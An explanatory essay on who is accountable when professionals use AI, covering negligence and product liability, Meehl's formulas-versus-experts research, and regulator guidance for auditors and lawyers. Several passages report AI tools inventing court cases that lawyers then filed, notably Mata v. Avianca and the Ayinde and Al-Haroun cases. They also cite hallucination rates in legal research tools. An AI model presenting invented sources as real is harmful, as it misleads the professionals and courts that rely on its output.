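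The obvious claim is that the doctor was negligent. Under the Bolam test, which dates from a 1957 case, a professional is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of her profession accepts. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that a later case, Bolitho, requires this body's opinion to withstand logical analysis. Expert witnesses would tell the court whether a competent doctor would have noticed that the tool had used the wrong kidney figure. The man would also have to prove that the right dose would probably have prevented the bleed, which is difficult because some patients bleed on that dose too.

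But perhaps the tool had passed its tests, had been right in the last thousand cases, and displayed a number mislabelled as his clearance. A competent doctor might then have relied on it. The defence would argue that she breached no duty, and the claim against her would fail if the court agreed, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

The NHS trust that employs the doctor must pay for her negligence, because employers are vicariously liable for their staff. It can't be vicariously liable for software, which is not a person, but it also owes its patients a duty that it cannot pass to anyone else. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a trust that buys a diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*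 (2026), a body with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The patient could then get compensation without proving that any individual at the hospital was at fault. It is less clear that a court would hold the trust liable if the developer had also been careful.

He could also sue the developer for negligence. In the Taskforce's example about misread scans, the developer may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. The claim may fail if a reasonable programmer could hardly have predicted the error. The company that trained the underlying general-purpose model usually faces even less legal risk. Whittaker, who advised on the statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that this company is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee.

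Under product liability, the man wouldn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect harmed him. But the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably doesn't cover AI that is purely software. Clyde & Co think it might cover a scanner with AI built in but not a chatbot that a clinician consults. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, proposes extending the law to AI systems, whether suppliers sell them inside a machine or over the internet.

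The European Union is further ahead. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026, so a tool already on sale before then stays under the old rules unless its maker substantially modifies it. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

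The directive largely closes Matthias's gap for compensation. A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the patient need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume the defect, although the manufacturer can contest that presumption. No contract can take these rights away from the patient. One version of the gap remains, because the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with existing scientific knowledge. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product.

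Much professional advice still lies outside the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so the woman who exchanged her pension for a lump sum could claim nothing under it. It also does not apply to information as such, and a software company might argue that a recommendation on a screen is only information. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

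Contract matters mostly between the businesses. An NHS patient has no contract with the hospital or the developer, but the trust can recover what it pays him if the developer has agreed to indemnify it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the risk that the developer will then be unable to pass the cost on to its own supplier. The pension client is better placed because she has a contract with her adviser's firm. Telling a client about the AI does not excuse a firm's failure to take reasonable care in choosing or supervising it, according to *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI?* (2026), by the law firm Cripps.

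### The duty to question a consultant

Professionals relied on other people's advice long before AI. A physician acts on a radiologist's reading, and a lawyer on a forensic accountant's analysis. Yao, who writes about American law, describes a duty to cross-examine such advice. The professional must use her own judgement, catch recommendations that are plainly wrong, and ask for clarification when the advice is ambiguous or outside the consultant's competence. If she follows a clearly unreasonable recommendation without checking it, she is partly at fault.

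However, she can question only what she can see. If the consultant hides how uncertain he is or presents a guess as a fact, liability moves back to him for negligent misrepresentation. Yao would apply the same rule to AI. A developer would have to show professionals how confident the system is, which sources it used and where it had little training data. A developer who hid this information would share the liability for any resulting harm.

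Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. If the program had presented the citations as retrieved from a database, the lawyers' reliance would have been easier to understand and the developer might have been liable. If it had labelled them as unverified, the fault would have been mainly the lawyers'. The scheme's rules for developers are still a proposal, but its rules for professionals are much closer to existing law. The Taskforce thinks a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent. Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* (2026) recounts that the High Court took a similar view of lawyers in *Ayinde* (2025).

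In the apixaban case, the doctor would have to ask which kidney figure the tool had used. She could find the mistake in seconds if the screen showed the formula and the numbers, but she would have to redo the calculation if it showed only "5 mg". Clyde & Co also advise clinicians to write down why they used a tool, what they asked it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. Such a note would help her in court and give her something to tell the patient.

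### Negligence through not using AI

A doctor could also be negligent for ignoring the machine. The Taskforce gives the examples of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is effective at finding cancerous tumours, and a solicitor who handles a large commercial case without advising the client to consider AI for reviewing the documents. In both situations, the court would ask whether a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism would have used the tool. Cripps expects the answer to depend on whether AI would have improved the quality, speed or cost of the work, or reduced the risk of error.

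For now, the Bolam test protects many professionals who work without AI, provided that a responsible body of colleagues does the same and has logical reasons. That protection will shrink as more colleagues adopt AI. A writer in the Law Gazette objects that the Taskforce counted only the purchase price of a system against it, and left out less visible drawbacks such as the loss of professionals' own skills. That loss matters for accountability because a doctor who no longer calculates doses herself is less able to notice when the tool gets one wrong.

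The same reasoning might apply to a doctor who uses the tool but overrules it. If she gets three doses in a hundred wrong and the tool gets one wrong, a patient harmed by her choice could ask why she didn't follow the recommendation. She might have had a good reason, such as a fact missing from the patient's record. But if courts side with patients often enough in such cases, her safest course will be to accept whatever the tool recommends, and she would still be responsible for a decision she had little part in making.

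### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's point is a serious objection to the whole argument from accountability. If the doctor could not have prevented the bleed, her signature gives the patient someone to complain about, but not someone who is really responsible.

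English law could have this effect. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith think it likely that clinicians would be held solely negligent for harm from software defects, even though the software shares in the decision. Medical Protection has warned that doctors could be "held wholly liable", according to a Guardian story that Patient Safety Learning reposted. In one of its examples, an AI system wrongly recommends more warfarin, another blood thinner, for a patient who then bleeds severely. Both are predictions rather than the results of cases, and Medical Protection is an organisation that defends doctors. The hospital's own duty to its patients should also shift some of the cost away from its staff, but it does not stop the regulator from disciplining the doctor.

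Defenders of the argument can reply that responsibility must come with the power to refuse. Matthias's own principle, that people are responsible only for what they can control, supports them. The doctor has that control if she is in a position to carry out a qualified human review, and if she then doesn't look, the blame is fairly hers. If the screen hid the kidney figure, the developer should bear the blame, and if the clinic gave her ten seconds for each patient, the trust should.

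This reply makes the arrangement fairer but also more expensive. Matthias dismissed checking by a human expert as the "trivial solution", because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available for every case. That is too strong, since checking a draft can take much less time than writing one, though experiments would have to show whether reviewers then catch the mistakes. But checking sixty renewals at three minutes each takes three hours, not ten minutes. If a hospital will not pay for those three hours, it is fairer to hold the hospital accountable for the doses than the doctor who signed them.

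## The case for letting the machine decide where it performs better

A hospital might refuse to pay for those three hours of checking because it doubts that the checking would improve the doses. Research going back to the 1920s gives some support to that doubt. In studies comparing trained people with simple formulas at predicting what will happen to someone, the formulas have rarely done worse. People who would give each task to whatever performs it best start from this research.

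### Trained people against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a trained person weighs the facts of a case in her head. In statistical prediction, a formula or table based on past cases combines the facts, and a clerk can apply it.

The sociologist Ernest Burgess devised one of the first such formulas for the parole board in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, offence and whether he had held a job, scored each 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men who scored at least 16 committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below five.

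Two prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. Extracts from Meehl's book in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show that they were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, slightly better than the formula's 76%. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the formula. The psychiatrists also set aside men they were unsure about, while the formula had to classify everyone. Recht reports that with a cut-off of ten favourable facts, the formula was right 86% of the time when it predicted success and 51% when it predicted failure, so the margin seems to depend on the cut-off.

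Studies of students are more relevant to the argument from context, because the experts in them had much more information than the formula used. At the University of Minnesota, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 new students from their school rank and one aptitude test. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, had the same two figures, further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The clerk's predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women. The counsellors' correlations were 0.35 and 0.69, which were not significantly different from the clerk's, so meeting the students had not helped them to predict grades.

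Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. He acknowledged that the evidence was limited, since nearly all the studies dealt with predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis, or success in education or training. He also noted that little was often known about the clinicians' skill, and that some researchers tested a formula on the same people they had used to set its weights, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is.

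Later reviews covered more studies and came to the same conclusion. In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in *Science* that there had been nearly 100 comparisons. Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to Recht's summary of the review, clinicians did substantially better in under 6% of the studies, and the two methods came within about five percentage points of each other in 48%.

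In roughly half the studies, the formula's main advantage may have been its lower cost. Meehl wrote in 1986 that it was unethical to charge a patient or the taxpayer ten times as much for a less accurate forecast because it felt "warmer" to the person who made it.

### Why a formula is hard to beat

Recht offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 20 of them will reoffend. A forecaster who knows only the files has no basis for treating the men differently. If he predicts that none will reoffend, he is right 80 times, and no other rule based on the files does better. He may have to give probabilities instead. A common way to score them is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the man reoffends and 0 if he doesn't. A forecast of 0.2 for everyone gives the lowest average penalty, 0.16, compared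 with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5.

The same reasoning works for any way of scoring. Let *q* be the share of people with a given file who have the outcome, and let *S* be the penalty for a forecast *p*. The best forecast is the one that minimises:

*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

This expression contains only the past rate and the scoring rule. If everyone agrees to judge forecasters by their average score, and the future resembles the past, the best method is to count similar past cases. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" and regards the contest as rigged, because someone has already reduced the problem to a few possible outcomes and data that a machine can process.

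The derivation shows that an expert with the same data can't beat the best formula, but it doesn't explain why experts so often do worse than crude formulas. The reason seems to be the way people combine facts. In another study that Meehl described, skilled judges read the notes of clients' first interviews and rated several fairly complex factors. A simple formula combining those ratings correlated 0.52 with the later progress of 47 new clients. The judges' own overall predictions from the same notes were no better than chance.

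A professional can therefore be good at noticing things but poor at combining them into a judgement. That supports dividing the work differently from most clinics. The doctor would examine the man who takes apixaban and record how frail he is and what else he takes, and the formula would weigh her observations together with his kidney result.

### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a professional could have a fact that the formula left out. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, which the table doesn't account for, but anyone who knows about it will predict that he will stay at home. A doctor is in the same position if she learns that her patient has been vomiting for three days and the dosing tool has no record of it.

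Meehl accepted that people can spot such exceptions. But he wanted to count how often they were right when they thought they had found one, since most reasons for overruling a formula are less obvious than a plaster cast. A patient may seem different, or the doctor may feel surer than usual. If a doctor's record in such cases was worse than the formula's, Meehl thought people should ignore her. He ended his book by predicting that "always the actuary will have the final word".

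Overriding a model's yes-or-no decisions improves accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, which is a demanding test. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 900 right, and an expert overrides 100 of the 1,000. In 40 of those cases she has found a true exception and corrects a mistake. In the other 60 the model was right, so she introduces one. The number of correct decisions falls to 900 + 40 − 60 = 880.

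| What the expert does | Overrides | Model was wrong | Model was right | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every decision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 820 |
| Overrides when she has a doubt | 100 | 40 | 60 | 880 |
| Overrides only when she is surest | 30 | 24 | 6 | 918 |

The expert's doubts in this example are informative, because the model is wrong in 40% of the cases she doubts, compared with 10% of all cases. Overriding the model whenever she doubts it still makes the results worse, because the model is right in the other 60% of those cases. If she instead ordered a blood test or telephoned the patient, and the answer settled each case, she would correct 40 mistakes without introducing any, and the total would rise to 940.

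With three or more options, as in the apixaban case, an expert can be right that the model is wrong and still choose another wrong answer, so more than half of her overrides must be justified. The threshold falls if the mistakes she corrects would have done more harm than the ones she introduces. If each would have done four times as much harm, overriding reduces total harm once the model is wrong in more than one case in five. The expert with 40 true exceptions in 100 would then be doing good, although her accuracy had fallen. A defender of formulas can answer that the developer should have built these differences in harm into the model, which is possible if someone can quantify them.

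Meehl also reported a study by Melton, in which 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students after an interview of up to an hour. Eleven of them did worse than a two-variable equation, and the other three did not do significantly better. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction and adjusted it tended to make it less accurate, although this result was only borderline significant. Seeing the statistical table brought the weaker counsellors up to the level of the good ones. The counsellors were graduate students, so the study is weaker evidence about experienced professionals.

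### How much professionals disagree

Comparing a machine with the average expert hides another problem, because a client sees only one expert. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgements of the same case "noise". Two of them gave identical cases to staff at an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the median difference between two underwriters' prices was 55%. If their average quote was £1,000, one might have asked £725 and the other £1,275. For claims adjusters, the difference was 43%. When the researchers asked 828 executives how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10%.

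Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* describes a study of criminal judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two judges chosen at random differed by three and a half years on average. Sentences vary partly because some judges are harsher than others, and partly because the same judge is harsher on a bad day. The largest part of the variation often comes from how judges react to particular kinds of case, with one hard on repeat offenders, for instance, and another on those who harm vulnerable victims.

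Noise adds to error in the same way as bias, which is a tendency to miss in one direction:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose surveyors value a house worth £300,000. Their valuations are right on average but typically vary by £30,000 either way. A machine always values it at £320,000. Its squared error is 400 million, against an average of 900 million for the surveyors, so a consistent machine can do better than professionals who are right on average.

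But some variation between professionals isn't error. One doctor gave the man a month of tablets at a lower dose and another telephoned him first, and both had good reasons. The figures show a failure only where there is a right answer or where people in the same position are entitled to the same treatment. There are also ways to reduce noise without delegating anything. Sibony and Sunstein suggest averaging several independent opinions, or scoring the parts of a decision separately before making it. The differences between judges shrank when the United States set mandatory sentencing ranges in the 1980s, and doubled after the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005.

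Language models have also made the machine's consistency less certain, because they can answer the same question differently on two occasions or when a client rewords it. Sibony and Sunstein describe algorithms as free of noise because the same input gives the same output, which is true of Burgess's score sheet but not always of a language model. A firm that wants consistency has to test both its software and its staff for it.

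### The same mistake for thousands of people

Consistency is a disadvantage when the machine is wrong. In the valuation example, every buyer in town who relied on the machine would overpay by £20,000, and a second opinion from the same model would not reveal the error. With human surveyors, some buyers would overpay, others would get a bargain, and a second opinion would often reveal the problem.

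In the earlier example, doctors choose the wrong dose for 3,000 of every 100,000 patients, and the system does so for 1,000. But the doctors' mistakes probably fall on all kinds of patients, while the system's could nearly all fall on thin, elderly people whose laboratory reports gave the wrong kidney figure. For them, the system could be much worse than a doctor. A lower average error rate therefore isn't enough to justify delegation. A hospital would also need the error rate for each group of patients that differs in ways that affect the dose.

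*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Australia's Robodebt scheme as a case of automated harm at scale. The government assumed that people had earned their yearly income evenly, and demanded welfare payments back from many whose work had been irregular. The rule was simple arithmetic, not AI. A caseworker who looked at the payslips could have seen the mistake, but the software repeated it across the country.

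One advantage of a shared mistake is that a developer can correct it for everybody at once, whereas nobody can retrain every doctor in a week. But someone has to find the mistake first, and it may appear years after the tests. Recht considers this the most worrying statistical problem, because populations change faster than people update the formulas. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, whereas medical risk scores can stay the same for decades. Suppose a new drug that affects kidney function comes into wide use after developers have trained a dosing model. Doctors have no past cases to go on either, but they can read about the drug, notice that several patients are unwell and stop following the old pattern. A person or another system has to do this for the model.

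### Outcomes that nobody can score

Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers. He thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. Parole has an outcome that researchers can count, but the woman's decision whether to exchange her pension for a lump sum has no single outcome of this kind. A formula could predict how much money each option would leave her, but she also cares about what she can manage alone and what her children will inherit.

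Recht adds that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no score captures, and that a person affected by a decision cares more about her own case than about the average. Meehl's contemporaries debated the second point. The psychologist Gordon Allport held that a delinquent from a group in which 80% reoffend does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered critics of medical statistics that if every patient were unique, doctors could not learn from past patients either. Hill's argument is more convincing where nobody knows the individual reasons, because a patient with no grounds to think himself an exception can do no better than go by what happened to people like him.

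The point about unscored benefits is harder to answer, but it doesn't show that the professional should decide. If the choice is between more money and less worry, the woman should make it. She needs forecasts of what each option would bring and someone to help her see what is at stake. A machine might provide the forecasts even if she wants to talk the choice through with a person.

### When the alternative is no advice

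All these comparisons assume that a professional is available. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that Americans on low incomes got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The World Health Organization projects a worldwide shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030. A tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer needs to know whether software is better than what she would do by herself, rather than whether it is as good as a lawyer.

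For people who have no professional to turn to, a system only has to be better than no help, and it could meet that standard while being clearly worse than a competent professional. But bad advice can be worse than none. A tenant who would have gone to court and explained herself might stay at home because a chatbot told her that the landlord's notice was invalid. To show that such software helps, researchers would have to compare tenants who use it with similar tenants who have no help, and count how many in each group keep their homes. Even a good result would justify delegation only for people without a professional. A similar result in medicine would not give a hospital reason to withdraw the doctor from a patient who already has one, unless the doctor's time would do more good elsewhere.

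### Outcomes, incomes and licences

In *The Future of the Professions*, Richard and Daniel Susskind go further than the argument from access, claiming that people never wanted professionals for their own sake. Patients want health and clients want their disputes resolved, and they go to doctors and lawyers because until recently there was no other way to get expert help. On this view, technology can divide a profession's work into parts and supply many of them without the professional, and a profession that resists is protecting its way of working rather than its clients.

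Much of this is persuasive for a repeat prescription, but less so where people also care how the decision is made. Sibony and Sunstein, who favour algorithms in many settings, accept that people may expect a fair hearing from a qualified human. The patient given the wrong dose also wanted an answer afterwards, which is not a health outcome. A client who can't tell good advice from bad can't simply buy a good outcome.

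A more suspicious argument is that licences protect their holders' incomes. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that AI now produces competent-looking judgement at almost no cost, while the limited number of licence holders keeps the price up. The difference goes to the professionals as rent, income beyond what they would earn in open competition. Meehl suspected a similar motive when he listed the fear of "technological unemployment" among the reasons psychologists rejected his findings.

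Lovén gives no figures on prices, and the effect could be smaller than he expects. If AI lets one solicitor do the work of five, solicitors can take on more clients and will have to compete for them, which should lower fees even if the number of licences stays the same. Fees would stay high mainly where each case still needs a fixed amount of the solicitor's own time. The professions' self-interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, and the companies that sell AI advice have their own interest in fewer licences.

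Lovén doesn't propose to abolish licences. AI has made plausible work cheap faster than it has made checking cheap, so he expects verified work to become the scarce good, and wants licences to certify that. He sketches three possibilities:

- A credential could cover one AI-assisted workflow instead of a whole profession. A nurse or pharmacist might qualify to run a particular dosing tool for stable patients on apixaban. Aviation has a precedent in the type rating, which a pilot needs for a specific aircraft in addition to her licence.
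- A credential could attach to liability. Its holder would be strictly liable for any AI output she signed, which means that she would have to pay for harm even if she had been careful.
- An auditor could certify the workflow itself, as happens with some investment research.

The liability credential would make clear who pays, but an individual doctor could hardly bear the cost of a developer's mistake, and the credential could turn her into the moral crumple zone that Elish described. The credential would suit a hospital or an insurer better. An insurer would also have a reason to measure how often the tool was wrong, since it would have to set a premium.

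Blycha and colleagues, drawing on Australian law among others, propose a register in which every AI system has at least one identified person or company legally responsible for it. Digital rules attached to the system would limit its authority, software would check each action against those rules as it happened, and the system could lose its authority immediately. The register treats AI systems as legal objects, which stops well short of licensing software as a practitioner. The man with the wrong dose could use the register to find out whom to sue, but the limits would protect him only if someone had foreseen his kind of case when writing them. Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing as an open question.

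Lovén's workflow credential fits the evidence on formulas best, because it would permit delegation task by task, where someone has measured the results. Its weakness is the comparison with aircraft. A type rating is useful because the aircraft changes little between flights, but a developer can replace the model behind a dosing tool overnight. The credential would then certify a workflow that no longer existed, unless the regulator required new tests before each change took effect.

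## The rule most regulators have chosen: AI may assist, a qualified person remains responsible

Lovén's workflow credential would need a new kind of licence and someone to test every tool. Most professional regulators have chosen a simpler rule, under which their members may use AI but a qualified person remains responsible for the work as if she had done it herself. In *AI accountability in professional services*, McArdle and Benz (2026) compared recent guidance for British auditors, barristers, solicitors and surveyors, and found the professions converging on this rule.

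### Why regulators chose it

The rule extends a duty professionals already had. Solicitors in England and Wales are accountable for work others do on their behalf, so a solicitor who files a trainee's draft is responsible for its mistakes. The client has the same protections if software wrote the draft.

The rule also works without new legislation. Codes of conduct require competence, honesty and proper supervision in terms general enough to cover tools much newer than the codes. A regulator can explain in a few pages how these duties apply to AI, and can discipline a careless member straight away. A legislature that wanted to license software would first have to decide who tests it, who pays for any harm it causes and when the licence lapses.

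Regulators also want their members to be free to use the tools. *Responsible Legal Augmentation*, a paper on the leading English case, finds that the court rejected both a ban on AI and uncritical enthusiasm for it. Professionals who will be punished for mistakes have a reason to find out which tools are reliable, so the regulator doesn't have to keep a list of approved products that would soon be out of date.

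However, making someone responsible for mistakes doesn't settle how much they have to check beforehand, and the professions differ a good deal on this.

### Auditors read the minutes but not every contract

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), no other audit regulator had done so, and the guidance sets out good practice rather than responding to failures. Accountability stays with the audit firm and the Responsible Individual, the person who signs the audit opinion. In Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*, Mark Babington, who directs the FRC's work on standards, said "You can't blame it on the box" and that accountability lies with audit partners,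 not the software's developers.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) sorts the risks to an audit into three categories:

- The output may be deficient. A language model can invent facts, leave them out, distort them, reason badly or contradict itself. The auditor can also cause the problem. If she asks a tool to assess each of a company's financial controls separately and add up the results, it may miss a weakness that several controls share.
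- An auditor may misuse a good output. A tool might search contracts for leases and summarise what it finds. If the auditor takes this for a summary of the whole contracts, she may overlook other obligations that belong in the accounts.
- The firm's own methods may fall short of auditing standards. AI can examine every contract instead of a sample, but its finding on each one may be less conclusive than an auditor's test would be. A firm that overlooked this would claim more assurance than it had.

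Firms can reduce the risk of a deficient output through tool design, testing before release, staff training and human review. The FRC lets them trade these off, so a tool that does consistently well in tests may need less review. A firm certifies each tool for a particular use, which resembles Lovén's workflow credential except that the firm certifies itself. It may decide to repeat the tests after an update that materially changes the tool's performance. If the firm notices the change, retesting partly solves the problem of a developer replacing the model overnight.

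Two worked examples in the guidance show how much the level of review can vary. In the first, a tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings and flags passages that may matter for the audit. The auditor must still read the minutes herself. The hypothetical firm considered a more complex system that might have made this unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistently good enough.

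In the second example, a tool looks for contracts whose revenue is likely to be misstated. A language model extracts terms such as bonuses and refunds and assesses the risk of less obvious clauses. A calculator then uses these findings to score each contract, and the auditor tests those that score above a threshold. She considers whether the selection fits what she knows about the company, but the firm doesn't require her to check how the tool classified each contract.

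Suppose the company has 2,000 contracts and 40 of them misstate revenue. An auditor using the firm's ordinary criteria picks 100 contracts and finds 10 of the 40. The tool picks 100 and finds 24. It misses 16 that no auditor will look at, but the old method misses 30. Checking the tool's result for all 2,000 contracts at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours. The FRC accepts this kind of reasoning. It thinks a higher risk of deficient outputs may be tolerable if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a serious error. In effect, it has accepted part of the argument for giving work to whatever performs best, while keeping a person responsible for the result.

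In both examples, the auditor records in the audit file that she used an AI tool and how its output affected her work. For the contracts, she also records why the tool was suitable, which contracts it selected and why, and what tests she performed on them. The firm keeps the technical documentation centrally.

In June 2026 the CCAB, the accountancy bodies' joint committee, issued a draft statement on the ethical use of AI. Under the draft, as summarised in ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*, accountants remain personally responsible, should tell clients how they use AI, and should use only business-grade tools that keep data secure. The draft also advises them to validate all inputs and outputs. This is hard to reconcile with the FRC's contract example unless testing the tool in advance counts as validation.

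The CCAB draft also warns of the temptation to rely on AI to cut costs at the expense of quality. Clients can add to that temptation. Scottish Financial News reports that KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, pressed its own auditor to accept a lower fee because AI would make the work cheaper. If fees fall faster than the time needed to check the tools, the partner who signs the audit will be responsible for work that the fee does not pay her to check.

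### Invented cases in the English courts

The leading English judgment on lawyers' use of AI is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Frederick Ayinde wanted the council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. One of them had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him during the review, although the statute only allows it to.

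The council's solicitor couldn't find the cases and asked for copies. The barrister drafted a reply calling the errors "cosmetic", and the law centre acting for Ayinde sent it. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and had them reported to their regulators.

The barrister denied using AI to prepare the document, and the High Court never established where the cases came from. It concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. The judges decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because the court couldn't use them to examine whether the people who trained and supervised her had also failed. They referred her to her regulator again, together with the solicitor who ran the law centre. They found no fault with a paralegal who had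 followed his instructions.

The court heard a second case at the same time, in which AI had definitely been used. Hamad Al-Haroun was suing a Qatari bank for £89.4 million. He had researched the law using public AI tools, among other sources, and his solicitor put the results into a witness statement without checking them. Of 45 citations in the papers, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and many of the others did not support the point made. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The court called the solicitor's failure to check "lamentable".

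The judges said that a lawyer who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court. These sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official law reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty also applies when the lawyer relies on research done by someone else.

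A court can punish a breach by criticising the lawyer publicly, making her pay the other side's wasted costs, striking out the case or referring her to her regulator. Public criticism alone will rarely be enough. A lawyer can be jailed for up to two years for contempt, but only if she knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. Carelessness is not contempt, so the solicitor in the second case was referred only to his regulator. If the deception was deliberate, the court can ask the police to investigate an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

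Before any of this happened, three bodies had warned the profession about the risk: the Bar Standards Board (which regulates barristers) in October 2023, the solicitors' regulator in November 2023 and the Bar Council in January 2024. The High Court concluded that publishing guidance was not enough. It told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps, and said that in future it would ask whether they had.

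Regulators and courts have since moved in that direction. The Bar Standards Board issued fuller guidance in May 2026, and the solicitors' regulator has published a warning notice. Slaughter and May's *first court case win for ai powered law firm* reports an immigration tribunal's warning that lawyers who fail to supervise the use of AI will probably be referred to their regulator. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, investigators will probably look beyond the person who made the mistake. They may ask which tools the firm had approved, what training it gave and who was supposed to check the work. If the firm has no answers, one lawyer's error could lead to a finding against its managers.

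The problem also occurs outside England. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions involving invented material, from courts in many countries. The database includes only cases where courts noticed the material and wrote about it, and some involve people who had no lawyer, so the total can't show how often lawyers fail to check.

### When a lawyer may check less

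American lawyers have had more flexible advice from the American Bar Association (ABA), the country's largest body for lawyers, which issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Under the opinion, a lawyer may need to check an AI tool's output less if the tool is made for legal work or does a limited task, particularly if her experience with it gives her reason to rely on it. The opinion is not binding, because the states discipline lawyers, but Mississippi's bar copied its wording on verification.

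The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that this is wrong, at least for legal research. A tool that has never invented a case may do so after its next update, and the ABA itself describes the technology as changing rapidly. Its opinion also cites a Stanford study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

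Those tools are now more than two years old, but as tools improve, personal experience becomes a less useful guide to whether they are safe. If a current product invents a case in one answer in a hundred, a lawyer has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of seeing no invented case in her first 50 answers. About six users in ten would therefore conclude from experience that the tool was safe. A lawyer who didn't look up the cases in those answers would have no evidence either way, because an invented case looks like a real one.

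The ABA's advice on contracts is easier to defend. A lawyer summarising many long contracts may test the tool on some of them and, if the summaries are accurate, may not need to read the rest. The National Law Review objects that the opinion leaves out how important the contracts are, whether the test sample resembles the others, and whether the developer changed the tool after the test. The FRC covers most of these points for auditors. Its imaginary firm tests the tool on contracts from different industries, includes deliberately ambiguous ones, and uses the tool only for suitable clients. A lawyer in a small practice would struggle to do as much for a single case.

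### A law firm that works through AI

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm there to provide its legal services entirely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the client uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract, and the system checks whether the claim is still in time and the debtor is solvent. It then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal demand for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, the system can prepare the court claim, the trial documents and the written argument.

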